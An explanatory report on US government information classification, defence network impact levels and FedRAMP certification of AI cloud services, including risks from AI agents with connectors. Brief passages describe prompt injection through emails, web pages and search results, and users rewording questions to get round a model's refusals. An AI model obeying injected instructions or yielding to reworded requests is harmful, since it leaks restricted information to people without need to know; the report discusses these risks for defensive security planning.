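# Security of AI systems on US federal and defence networks

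## How the US government sorts information, networks and AI systems

US federal agencies use commercial AI models on computer networks that also hold tax records, personnel files, military plans and intelligence reports. The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, offers them to its whole workforce. Companies built most of these products for customers on the open internet. The government divides its information by sensitivity, keeps the most sensitive kinds on separate networks, and requires a senior official to accept the risk of each system before it is used. AI systems have to fit into these arrangements, nearly all of which are older than today's AI models.

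### The sensitivity ladder

The US government ranks information by sensitivity. The lowest level is information that an agency has released to the public or could release. The next level is unclassified information that no specific rule covers, such as a routine internal memo. Agencies must still secure this information under the general federal law on information security.

The next level is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) defines as information that is not classified but that agencies must or may protect under a statute, a regulation or a government-wide policy. Examples include taxpayer data, patient records and export-controlled engineering drawings. Agencies cannot create their own categories without an existing legal basis, and the National Archives, which runs the programme under a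 2010 executive order, keeps the registry of approved categories. If the underlying law sets specific handling rules, the information is "CUI Specified". All other CUI is "CUI Basic" and follows a common set of rules. Access to CUI does not require a security clearance, but it must further a lawful government purpose and not be forbidden by a law or an approved limit on distribution.

The three classification levels sit above CUI. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines each level by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure. That harm is damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret information and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret information. Only an official with delegated authority may make the initial decision to classify information, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information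 must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of important installations. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

Different categories of protected information rest on different legal authorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, presidents have set classification policy by executive order more regularly than Congress has by statute. A later president can therefore rewrite much of it without new legislation. Some nuclear information is an exception, because its classification rests on the Atomic Energy Act. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) draws on many separate laws and rules, so a new executive order could change the common handling scheme but could not remove protections set by statute, such as those tax law gives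 to tax returns.

Under Obama's order, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information before seeing it. Need to know depends on the person's work, so two analysts with identical clearances may have access to different files. A few senior officials may also create special access programs, which restrict the most exposed information to a small group when the normal rules for its level would not protect it well enough. Much intelligence about sources and methods is held in similar compartments and is called "sensitive compartmented information". A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to any compartment, even one at Secret level.

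An AI search assistant that shows every user of a Secret network the contents of every Secret document on it would violate the need-to-know requirement, even if no files left the network.

### Networks that mirror the ladder

The US government separates information by sensitivity, mainly by keeping it on different networks. Public information can be on the internet. The Defense Department uses NIPRNet (the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network) for everyday unclassified work and SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network) for Secret information. Top Secret information is kept on other networks, including the intelligence community's Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System.

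Although NIPRNet is unclassified, it carries CUI and data that directly support military operations. According to the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), disclosing such data can be expected to have a "serious adverse effect" on operations, assets or individuals. A spare-parts order, travel booking or duty roster may reveal little on its own, but NIPRNet holds very large numbers of these records. It also connects to the internet through access points that the department controls. An AI system on NIPRNet may therefore have access to both sensitive records and a route to the internet.

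SIPRNet has no ordinary connection to the internet, so a company cannot simply let Secret users log in to its public AI service. DISA requires a cloud service for Secret information to run entirely on infrastructure that is dedicated to government use and separate from the provider's other infrastructure. Access must be over private connections to SIPRNet or other approved circuits. The provider runs a copy of its service there, which DISA expects to closely resemble the commercial version. Data, software updates and new models have to enter through a guarded boundary. A cross-domain solution is an approved device or service that passes selected data between networks of different classification.

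A network's level is the highest level of information it is approved to hold. Unclassified files can lawfully be stored on a Secret network, and many are. A spill occurs when information reaches a system not approved for its sensitivity level. For example, pasting a Secret paragraph into an email on NIPRNet is a spill even if no outsider sees it.

### Certification, authorisation and clearance

Three kinds of approval stand between a commercial AI product and a government user, and everyday speech tends to merge them into one.

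Certification applies to cloud services. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses a service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The Defense Department's chief information officer wrote in a 2025 guide to cloud security that FedRAMP is "not enough" for the department, which also requires its own provisional authorisation. A DISA official grants this to a specific service offering, not to the whole company. An AI application that a vendor builds on someone else's approved cloud can inherit some of that cloud's protections, but it still needs its own provisional authorisation.

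An authorisation to operate (ATO) covers one system in its actual setting. The authorising official signs it and answers for the risk. The agency has to consider what no central assessor can know, namely which data it will put into the service, how it has configured the service and what else it has connected. Two agencies can buy the same AI service with the same certification, but the risk differs if one uses it to tidy the wording of press releases and the other links it to every employee's mailbox. When an official of one defence component signs an ATO, only that component may use the service. Use across the department requires DISA's signature.

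In the strict sense, a clearance belongs to a person. The conditions in Obama's order apply to people, who can sign a nondisclosure agreement and face penalties for breaking it. A different part of the order covers software and obliges agencies to ensure that their information systems prevent access by unauthorised persons. An AI model therefore has no clearance, although the word often appears in the news. The headline of Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) refers to the approval of products for networks. Cloud services still need human administrators, and DISA requires them to be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons" if the service holds CUI or anything above it.

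FedRAMP long called its approval an "authorization", the word that agencies also use for the ATO. It switched to "certification" in 2026 to end the resulting confusion, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. The statute behind the programme still uses the old word, so FedRAMP (2026) treats a certified service as meeting the legal requirement to be "FedRAMP authorized". The Defense Department has also kept the name of its provisional authorisation.

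### How the scales compare

The Defense Department grades cloud services by impact level (IL). FedRAMP graded them as Low, Moderate or High until its 2026 rules introduced certification classes A to D. The table shows both systems beside the sensitivity ladder. DISA's January 2025 guides use the older FedRAMP labels, so the table gives each label with the class that replaced it.

| Information | Defence impact level | FedRAMP baseline under that level | Usual connection |
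|---|---|---|---|
| Public information, and other unclassified information that is not CUI | IL2 | Moderate (now Class C) | Internet |
| CUI | IL4 | Moderate (now Class C), plus defence controls | NIPRNet |
| CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | IL5 | High (now Class D), plus defence controls | NIPRNet |
| Confidential and Secret | IL6 | High (now Class D), plus defence controls and controls for classified information | SIPRNet |
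| Top Secret | None in DISA's guides; "IL7" in announcements | None | Top Secret networks |

The table simplifies actual practice. A FedRAMP class reflects how much assurance information a provider commits to supply, how often and in what depth. FedRAMP warns agencies against reading it as a grade of security or as a label for sensitive data, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the classes as levels of security. A well-defended service may hold only Class B because its owner does not want to pay for more reporting. FedRAMP considers Class B adequate for most systems where a breach would do little harm, and for some where it would do more, if the agency adds its own safeguards. Class A is for pilots and very low-risk uses. No defence level in the table is based on Class A or Class B.

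"Impact level" also has two meanings. Under a government-wide standard, each agency rates its own systems as low, moderate or high impact according to the harm a breach would do, and CUI Basic must be rated at least moderate for confidentiality. The numbered levels, such as IL5, belong only to the Defense Department. DISA calls it inaccurate to use them for a FedRAMP approval, so a vendor that advertises "FedRAMP IL5" is mixing the two schemes.

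Information's classification does not always determine its level on the defence scale. The responsible authorising official decides whether CUI goes to IL4 or IL5. National security systems, meaning those that serve intelligence, weapons or military command, must have at least IL5, even when everything on them is unclassified. IL6 covers both Confidential and Secret information, which the executive order treats as separate levels.

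DISA's official scale ends at Impact Level 6 (IL6), which covers information up to Secret. Its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) leaves missions above Secret to other policies. The Pentagon nonetheless announced in May 2026 that companies would deploy AI at "Impact Level 7" (IL7). Breaking Defense describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) instead reports that IL6 and IL7 networks both handle information up to Secret. Breaking Defense's description is more plausible, because IL7 would be redundant if it also stopped at Secret. DISA's January 2025 guides set requirements for the other levels, but no public DISA document does so for IL7.

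Readers will see both the old and new FedRAMP terms at the end of 2026. FedScoop reported that the new rules were optional from 4 July and become mandatory on 1 January 2027.

### What an AI agent is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text in response. In a chatbot, a person reads the response and decides what to do next. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as file search, email, code execution or a web browser. A chatbot and an agent may use the same model, but they differ in the software around it and in how much that software can do before a person checks.

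Suppose a supply officer asks an agent to find out why a delivery of parts is late and to write to the unit waiting for it. The surrounding software passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model generates a tool call, which is a short structured instruction, to search the officer's email for the order number. The model cannot carry out the search itself, so the software runs it, usually with the permissions of the officer's account or of an account that administrators created for the agent. The software then adds the results to the model's input, and the model generates the next step, perhaps a query to a supply database. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer, or a message that the software sends. A long task can involve hundreds of these steps.

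A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and a source or service, such as a mail system, a document library or a personnel database. Connectors largely determine what an agent can access. A chatbot without them has only what people type or upload, and its answer goes back to the person who asked. Once an administrator adds connectors to email and shared files, the agent can gather material the user has never opened and send it to people the user did not intend to contact.

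Everything the model uses at a given step must fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at one time, which is hundreds of pages or more in current models. The window holds the user's request, the agency's standing instructions, the retrieved emails and the model's own earlier output as one sequence. A classification marking is part of that text and does not by itself restrict how the model uses the rest. Unless developers build a separate mechanism to track markings, a sentence from a restricted document can end up in a summary for someone who is not allowed to read that document.

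Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes or past exchanges that the software keeps between sessions and later puts back into the context window. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but it also lets information from one task resurface in another months later, when the user may have changed jobs and no longer have a need to know.

Because the context window mixes instructions with retrieved material, outsiders can try to add their own instructions to material the AI system reads, such as an email or a web page. Text that makes the system follow these instructions is called prompt injection.

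### How widely agencies use AI

On the civilian side, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that eleven agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI in their inventories for 2024, up from 32 in 2023. The inventories count projects, so a small trial counts the same as a tool for an entire department. They also predate the bulk purchases of commercial assistants that the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, began arranging in August 2025.

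Figures for the Defense Department are more recent and count people. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, reported that the department's main platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini approved for IL5, including CUI. The other two models followed. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the platform, according to a department count reported by Martin. That is roughly four in ten of the three million or more people the department's version of ChatGPT was built for. The count includes anyone who has ever tried the site and does not distinguish people who ask an occasional question from those who run agents over their files.

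Use on classified networks is harder to measure. Anthropic's Claude was running on these networks, inside a Palantir system called Maven, before the department reached its agreements with eight other companies in May 2026. The department did not announce when users would have access to those companies' models.

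## Deciding how sensitive an AI system's data is

An agency has to decide how sensitive an AI system's data is before it can choose a cloud service or ask an official to accept the risk. Security staff call this step categorisation. An ordinary database may keep the same category for years, but an agent's category can change whenever an administrator adds a connector. Some of the text an agent produces also needs protection.

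### Rating a system under FIPS 199

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the government's technical security standards. Civilian agencies follow its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199. It does not apply to classified information or to national security systems.

The agency starts with types of information, such as medical records or contract files, and rates how much harm each of three kinds of failure could do to operations, assets or individuals. A loss of confidentiality is unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity is unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is disruption of access. A low rating means a limited effect, such as a minor financial loss. Moderate means a serious effect, which can include significant harm to people but not death or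 life-threatening injury. High means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of life or an agency that can no longer perform one of its primary functions.

For each of the three objectives, the system gets the highest rating of any information on it, which NIST calls the "high water mark". Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of these three ratings becomes the system's overall rating, which determines the minimum security controls.

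Suppose a civilian agency sets up an agent to answer employees' questions and connects it to three repositories, one after another. The repositories' ratings come from NIST's examples. Routine administrative files are Low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sensitive contract files from before a call for bids are Moderate for confidentiality and integrity and Low for availability. Law-enforcement investigative files are High for confidentiality and Moderate for integrity and availability.

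| Repositories connected to the agent | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative files | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Administrative and contract files | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Administrative, contract and investigative files | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |

An agent that began by answering questions about leave forms is now a High system. If the agency chose a cloud service suited to Moderate data, it has to move the agent to one suited to High data, remove the newest connector, or build a separate agent for investigators with its own index, logs and memory. An approving official who looked only at the model and the cloud service would miss the change, because neither has changed.

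The high-water-mark rule refers to information "resident" on a system. Even if the investigative files stay in their repository and the agent only reads them, the agent's own system soon holds copies of the passages it retrieves, because they enter its context window and usually its logs.

The formula gives a minimum, and managers can go above it. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant runs a control system for a large military installation. The formula gives Low for confidentiality, but the managers raise it to Moderate because a breach could expose how the system works. Agencies have a similar reason to use their judgement when rating AI agents. FIPS 199 leaves running programs out of the calculation, on the assumption that the ratings of the data already reflect the worst case. That assumption is weaker for an agent that can send email or run code, because it can do harm in places whose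 data it never reads.

Similarly, a collection on a classified system is classified at least as high as its most sensitive item. Connecting an agent on NIPRNet to a Secret repository would cause a spill, meaning that classified data would reach an unclassified network. An agent that needs Secret files therefore has to run on a Secret network from the start.

### When unclassified facts add up to a secret

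The high water mark can still be too low, because several unclassified facts can be classified when combined. Obama's order allows this "classification by compilation" when the combined facts reveal an association or relationship that they do not reveal individually, and that association or relationship meets the usual standard for classification.

Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (first published as an article in 1992) describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one US missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It is unclear whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, should then be classified. In a real case, a newspaper reporter requested readiness-related ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified, and the trial court ordered the release of the full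 set, pointing out that different people could request the units one at a time. In 1982 the appeals court reversed that decision and accepted that the full set could be classified.

Quist argues that a mere collection of unclassified items should stay unclassified. If the items really need no protection, an adversary can collect them too, so classifying the collection costs money and protects nothing. If the collection does reveal a secret, someone should have classified at least one of the items earlier. Quist makes an exception when the compiler adds expert judgement, for example by selecting the reliable figures or commenting on them.

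The argument is persuasive for public information but weaker on government networks, where much unclassified information is not public. A foreign intelligence service cannot request duty rosters and parts orders from NIPRNet one by one, but an AI agent with the right connectors can retrieve thousands of them in a single task.

Suppose a logistics officer asks such an agent which units will be short of parts next month. The agent searches parts orders, duty rosters and travel bookings, then drafts a page listing the units, the missing parts and the dates when replacements will arrive. None of the source records is classified, but the page describes the readiness of a force and may well be classified. An analyst would have needed days to produce it by hand and would probably have had some awareness of what the results meant. The officer has asked a routine question and may not notice anything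 unusual about the answer. The agent has also done much of what Quist counts as adding value, since it selected the relevant records and drew a conclusion from them.

Labels on the individual documents do not catch this, because the sensitive fact is a relationship between records and no single record has a label for it. Software can give the agent's output the highest label among its sources, but here that label is CUI at most. Quist describes the same weakness in marking documents by hand, where a classifier who judges each paragraph separately can overlook what the paragraphs reveal together.

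The rules rely on people to notice when information may need classification. Under Obama's order, an employee who produces something that seems to need it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Under an earlier version of the order, the Navy was directing its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations, in which individually unclassified items can become classified when combined, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Far more people can now create a compilation by accident. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* put GenAI.mil at more than 1.7 million users by late August 2026. The essay also reports a warning from Pentagon officials that models could combine unclassified information into classified output, though it names neither the officials nor a case in which this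 happened.

An agency categorising an agent should therefore consider combinations of repositories as well as each repository alone. If parts orders and travel bookings together would reveal a deployment, the agency can give separate agents access to each, limit how many records one request may retrieve, or put the whole system on a classified network. None of these measures is complete, because nobody can list every revealing combination in advance.

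### What inherits the data's sensitivity

An AI system also creates new data from the data it reads, and rules older than language models cover most of it. FIPS 199 requires agencies to protect system information, such as password files, at the level of the most sensitive user information on the system. For classified material, Obama's order requires anyone who extracts or summarises it to carry the markings forward, list the sources and apply the longest period of classification among them. Classified information remains classified even if a marking is missing.

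Prompts are the simplest case, because users paste protected text into them. A prompt can be sensitive even if it contains no document. For example, if an investigator asks an agent for everything about a named official, the question reveals the investigation.

An AI system's output may not show where its content came from. *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, describes an analyst who receives a summary drawn from a document above their access level. The analyst never sees the document, so nothing on the screen reveals the breach.

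An AI agent's logs combine prompts, outputs and tool call results. Agencies often send these logs to a separate monitoring service, where administrators may be able to read material from offices whose files they cannot open directly. That service needs to be rated for the same data as the agent.

A search index also contains a copy of the data. To let an agent search by meaning, software typically splits documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its content. It usually stores the passage with the numbers. If an office deletes a document or tightens access to it, the passages remain searchable until someone updates the index. An agent's stored memory raises the same problem, and its notes may also combine several sources without showing which ones.

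Agencies can hold less derived data by deleting it sooner. The National Archives issued guidance in August 2026 on when to preserve AI-related material, and Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reported that the guidance offers no "one size fits all" approach. A log's status as a federal record is separate from its sensitivity, so a Secret log is still Secret today even if the agency may lawfully delete it next week. Deleting logs early also deprives investigators of evidence they need to work out what an agent disclosed.

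Model weights are the hardest case. They are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what a model generates. Reading a file through a connector doesn't change the weights, but a model trained on that file can absorb parts of it and sometimes reproduce them word for word. The cautious approach is to assign the weights at least the same level as the most sensitive training data, because nobody can inspect billions of numbers and certify that a particular secret is absent. Removing one document's influence later is also difficult.

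### Training models on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, companies had already deployed models that could read classified data but not learn from it. The Pentagon wanted to set up secure environments for the training. It would still own the data, and company employees would need a security clearance to see any of it. It also planned to test how well models performed with unclassified data before using classified data.

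Training a model on classified data could teach it the vocabulary and patterns of surveillance reports or battlefield assessments, which are scarce on the public internet. The main objection is that the model could reveal information to users who have no need to know it. If the training data includes reports that identify a human source, and the department then offers the model to everyone on a Secret network, a user with a valid clearance but no connection to that operation might ask an ordinary question and receive the source's name. A retrieval system can check a user's permissions before it fetches a file, but a model's weights contain no access list and are the same for every user. Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions, but users can often get around a refusal by rewording the question.

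The plan's safeguards of government ownership and cleared staff make it less likely that secrets will reach a company's commercial products or uncleared employees, but they do little to keep one cleared user's information from another. The trial with unclassified data could show how much better a model performs when trained on documents than when given them to read. If the gain is small, the department has little reason to accept the risk of training on classified data.

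A stronger reply would be to restrict the training data or the users. The department could train a shared model only on material that all its users may see, and leave compartmented reports in repositories that check permissions. Or it could train a separate model for each compartment and admit only people cleared into that compartment. Either choice loses some of the benefit of training one model on all the data. Compilation is also a problem here, because a model trained on many thousands of Secret reports might reveal patterns that warrant a higher classification than any single report.

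### Using AI to classify information

The Pentagon is also trying to use AI to make classification decisions more consistent. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale deployment of automated classification within six months (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Air Force's top civilian official is in charge of the pilot, which uses the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. Federal News Network published *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* on 24 November 2026.

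Feinberg justifies the pilot by arguing that outdated procedures produce incorrect classifications, slow innovation and keep data where other units cannot use it. In an August notice, the Air Force described hundreds of officials with original classification authority working with old software, high error rates and frequent over-classification. It also reported a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. The Air Force also wants to share data faster for combat. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* links the system to Joint All Domain Command and Control, the department's effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services.

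Part of the problem is the classification guides, the written instructions on which facts about a programme are classified and at what level. In AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*, Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, complains that most guides are on paper, so their writers cannot easily compare them, and that some are so ambiguous that the same document could come out as unclassified or Top Secret. A related Air Force tool called Battering Ram digitises the guides. This modest use of AI is probably helpful, because people could find contradictions between guides before any software applied them.

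Feinberg's larger aim is for ACME to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. This could mean a reliable database of officials' decisions or a system that in effect makes them, but Obama's order permits only the database. Only designated officials may make original decisions, and even a person who copies existing markings onto a new document must be identifiable and trained. Software can suggest a label, but a person must be responsible for it. This safeguard will be weak if one official approves thousands of suggestions a day.

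The small scale of the first deployment and the named official in charge are also safeguards. Early reporting includes much less detail on how the department will measure errors, and the Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's questions about which models it would use. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, Gelbard and Hamilton describe one way to measure errors. They trained language models on declassified government documents and compared each model's labels with the original human labels. The best model, DeBERTa, identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower label. Its macro F1 score, which balances missed documents against false alarms and counts every classification level equally, was 0.75 out of 1.

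DeBERTa is far smaller and older than the models available in late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how well ACME will perform. The problems with the test would apply to any model. Gelbard and Hamilton had limited data and poor scans, and classification markings left in the text could reveal the correct label. The human labels were also uncertain. If the official who first classified a document marked it too high, a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. A better test would have several trained officials label the same documents independently, and would measure how often they disagree before comparing them with the software.

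The test should also count under-marking and over-marking separately. Under-marking can expose a capability or a plan to an adversary, and that exposure can't be reversed. Over-marking does slower damage. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that over-marking can keep information from organisations that need it, including coalition partners. The Mack Institute at Wharton says it delays approval to share intelligence with allies, and considers human review necessary. Quist adds that a classification system loses credibility when it covers information that plainly cannot be protected.

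A developer who fears leaks will be tempted to set the software to apply the higher label whenever the right one is unclear. Obama's order requires the lower label when there is significant doubt, and it forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. Civilian agencies face the same temptation. The government plans to use AI to help redact documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and Dent (2026) warned in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that agencies might withhold even more as a result.

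Wallin thinks that most information is not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much, which is a reason to automate the labelling of routine material. But a tool that was 99% accurate would still mislabel 1.4 million pages of the paper backlog, and Wallin warns that adversaries could piece together secrets from many separate releases. It would be sensible to let software handle routine labels while officials check every proposal to lower a classification and a random sample of the rest. The officials would need to review related documents in batches, because if they checked page by page they would miss the same thing the software misses, which is secrets that documents reveal only in combination.

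## Certifying AI cloud services for civilian agencies

Once a civilian agency has rated the data that an AI system will hold, it needs a cloud service with suitable protection. The FedRAMP programme certifies these services for unclassified information only. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FedRAMP's *Timeline* traces the programme's present direction to a July 2024 memorandum, M-24-15, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called for a larger marketplace and more automation.

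At the start of fiscal year 2025, final FedRAMP approval took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years (FedRAMP, 2025). At that pace, an AI model could be out of date before any agency could use it. FedRAMP announced a faster route, called 20x, in March 2025. An older route, Rev5, remains open for now, and the Consolidated Rules for 2026 govern both.

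### Rev5 and 20x

Rev5 takes its name from the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, which are safeguards such as limiting failed log-in attempts or testing a contingency plan. The provider explains how it meets each control required for its class, traditionally in long Word and Excel documents. It usually also needs a sponsor, an agency that completes its own authorisation to operate (ATO) for the service and sends FedRAMP the signed letter. Finding a sponsor is hard for a company with no federal customers.

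FedRAMP 20x does not require a sponsor. It replaces the list of controls with short statements of results that a provider must achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of these in ten groups, including access management, logging, recovery and supply chain risk. One indicator is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. The provider decides how to achieve and measure this. For example, a program could compare every account's permissions with an approved list each hour and record any mismatch.

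The two routes are becoming more alike. FedRAMP maps most of the indicators to SP 800-53 controls, and Rev5 providers must replace their Word and Excel templates with machine-readable files. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*. Existing ones stay active until at least 31 December 2028.

Applications for 20x opened on 3 August 2026 for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D late in the year and offer it formally in early 2027. The Consolidated Rules become mandatory in January 2027, but a 20x provider can usually wait until its next independent assessment to comply. FedRAMP's transition schedule makes the rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities mandatory for 20x earlier, on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

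### Listing the service and setting its boundary

A provider first applies for a listing on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalogue of services. A new listing does not mean the service is approved. FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) requires the provider to show that agencies will use the product directly or as part of another cloud service, so a company that supplies a model for someone else's assistant can qualify. The provider must report progress every quarter and schedule an assessment for Class B, C or D within two years, or FedRAMP removes the listing.

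The provider then decides which parts of its service need assessment. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider must also document how information flows between the parts.

Suppose a company sells agencies a research assistant. The company runs the website, but a second company hosts the model, a third performs web searches and a fourth stores the logs.

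The model host is within scope because it receives prompts and excerpts from agency documents. The assistant's provider must document how it uses the host, why it needs the host, and what it does to limit possible harm to federal data.

The search service meets both parts of the test, although the provider might be tempted to leave it out because it receives only short queries. Those queries can be sensitive in themselves, and the search results could carry a prompt injection that changes what the assistant does with other data.

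The log store is in scope because it holds copies of prompts and answers. It could still be in scope if it kept only user names and times, because FedRAMP applies the same test to metadata.

An outside service can be within scope without its own certification. Since 2 November 2026, Marketplace pages have listed each product's third-party resources, with the certified ones separate from the rest, according to the change log from FedRAMP (2026). An approving official can use this list to check whether the company hosting the model is certified.

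FedRAMP does not cover software that an agency installs on its own machines and that the provider does not fully manage. FedRAMP gives "agents" as an example, meaning installed helper programs in general, but the exclusion can also apply to AI agents. If an employee installs a coding agent on a laptop, the cloud model it calls may be certified, but the program that reads files and runs commands is not. The agency itself has to assess that program.

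### Assembling and checking the evidence

The provider puts its evidence into a certification package. FedRAMP (2026) requires this package to include an overview of the service, a record of how the provider meets and checks each requirement, and a real or sample copy of the regular report it will send agencies after certification. The provider must have confirmed within the previous seven days that the package reflects the current state of the service. It must apply in its own name and remains responsible for errors, even if a consultant prepared the material.

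For Classes B, C and D, an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises must have completed an assessment within the previous three months. An assessor can update an assessment that is three to nine months old by reviewing what has changed since.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a safeguard is in place, from validation, which establishes that it works. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the provider first shows that the blocking rules exist, then that they stop traffic. For an AI assistant, an assessor might verify that the software separates agencies' accounts, then try to retrieve one agency's prompts from another's account. Assessors must examine the technical measures themselves, including code where appropriate, and not rely on documents or screenshots.

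The assessment is repeated every year. A 20x assessment covers every indicator each time. A Rev5 assessment covers a set list of important controls every year and all applicable controls at least once every three years.

### Requirements for each class

The table gives the 20x requirements for each class.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older label | FedRAMP Ready | Low | Moderate | High |
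| Outside assessment | Recent audit under another framework | Yearly FedRAMP assessment | Yearly FedRAMP assessment | Yearly FedRAMP assessment |
| Automated checks for each indicator | Optional | At least 1 recommended | At least 2 required | At least 4 required |
| Historical metrics | Optional | Recommended | 6 months required | 18 months required |

Multiple checks help because one can catch what another misses. For the indicator on access, a Class C provider could compare permissions with an approved list and also regularly try to open forbidden files. But FedRAMP specifies only the number of checks, so two weak checks that measure nearly the same thing could meet the requirement. This makes the assessor's judgement of their quality matter more.

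The historical metrics show whether safeguards kept working between assessments, but a new service can receive its first certification without the full history if it has the measuring tools in place and agrees to meet the requirement later. An agency that buys a recently launched Class C assistant should check how many months of data exist.

For Class A, a provider must have completed one of the following within the past 12 months: a SOC 2 Type II report, a FedRAMP Rev5 review (including the old "Ready" assessment) or an assessment by GovRAMP, a similar programme for state and local governments. A SOC 2 Type II report is an auditor's account of how well a company's controls worked over a period, and many software companies already have one for their business customers. The provider must also address seven of the 46 indicators, which cover areas such as encryption, log-ins and network traffic.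 A separate check by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor is optional.

A Class A provider must identify which parts of its service are in scope, but the rule on documenting third-party resources isn't mandatory for it. FedRAMP's rules on announcing significant changes don't cover Class A either. An AI company could therefore replace the model in a Class A service without sending agencies the formal notice required for higher classes. An agency that wants this notice should ask for it in the contract.

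### The agency's own authorisation

Each agency still has to complete its own authorisation to operate (ATO) for a certified service. FedRAMP (2026) also requires agencies to review the provider's guide to secure settings and send FedRAMP a copy of the authorisation letter. Agencies should consider the third-party resources behind the service and read the provider's regular reports. They should not authorise use of a Class A service beyond 12 months unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class.

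Agencies now have more to check about encryption. FedRAMP used to assume that all federal customer data was sensitive. It now expects encryption that meets the government's FIPS 140 standard only for sensitive data, and providers document where they use it. An agency whose employees will put controlled unclassified information into prompts should confirm that this encryption protects the prompts, the search index and the logs.

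An agency may ask a provider to clarify its package, but it can require additional material only if the agency head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need". That official must also notify FedRAMP. The restriction prevents dozens of agencies from each sending the same company a different questionnaire, but it also makes it harder for an agency to demand evidence such as the results of a provider's prompt-injection tests. The agency can still test its own configuration, and needs to do so before approving an AI agent.

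### The AI priority track

In August 2025 the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior technology officials from across the government, asked FedRAMP to move conversational AI services ahead of other work. FedRAMP (2025) began doing so on 18 August for services designed for routine use by federal workers. A service had to meet five criteria:

- It offers features for large organisations, including single sign-on, automatic account management, access based on a user's role, and real-time analytics.
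- It keeps customer data separate and protected, and anything a model learns from that data stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the council specifically recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing government contracts.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

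The data-separation requirement makes it less likely that one agency's prompts will resurface in another's answers, but none of the criteria covers prompt injection.

FedRAMP added OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to the track in September 2025. OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November, but FedRAMP could not meet with providers during the government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November. The track also gave access to a second pilot, at the Moderate level, which began on 18 November.

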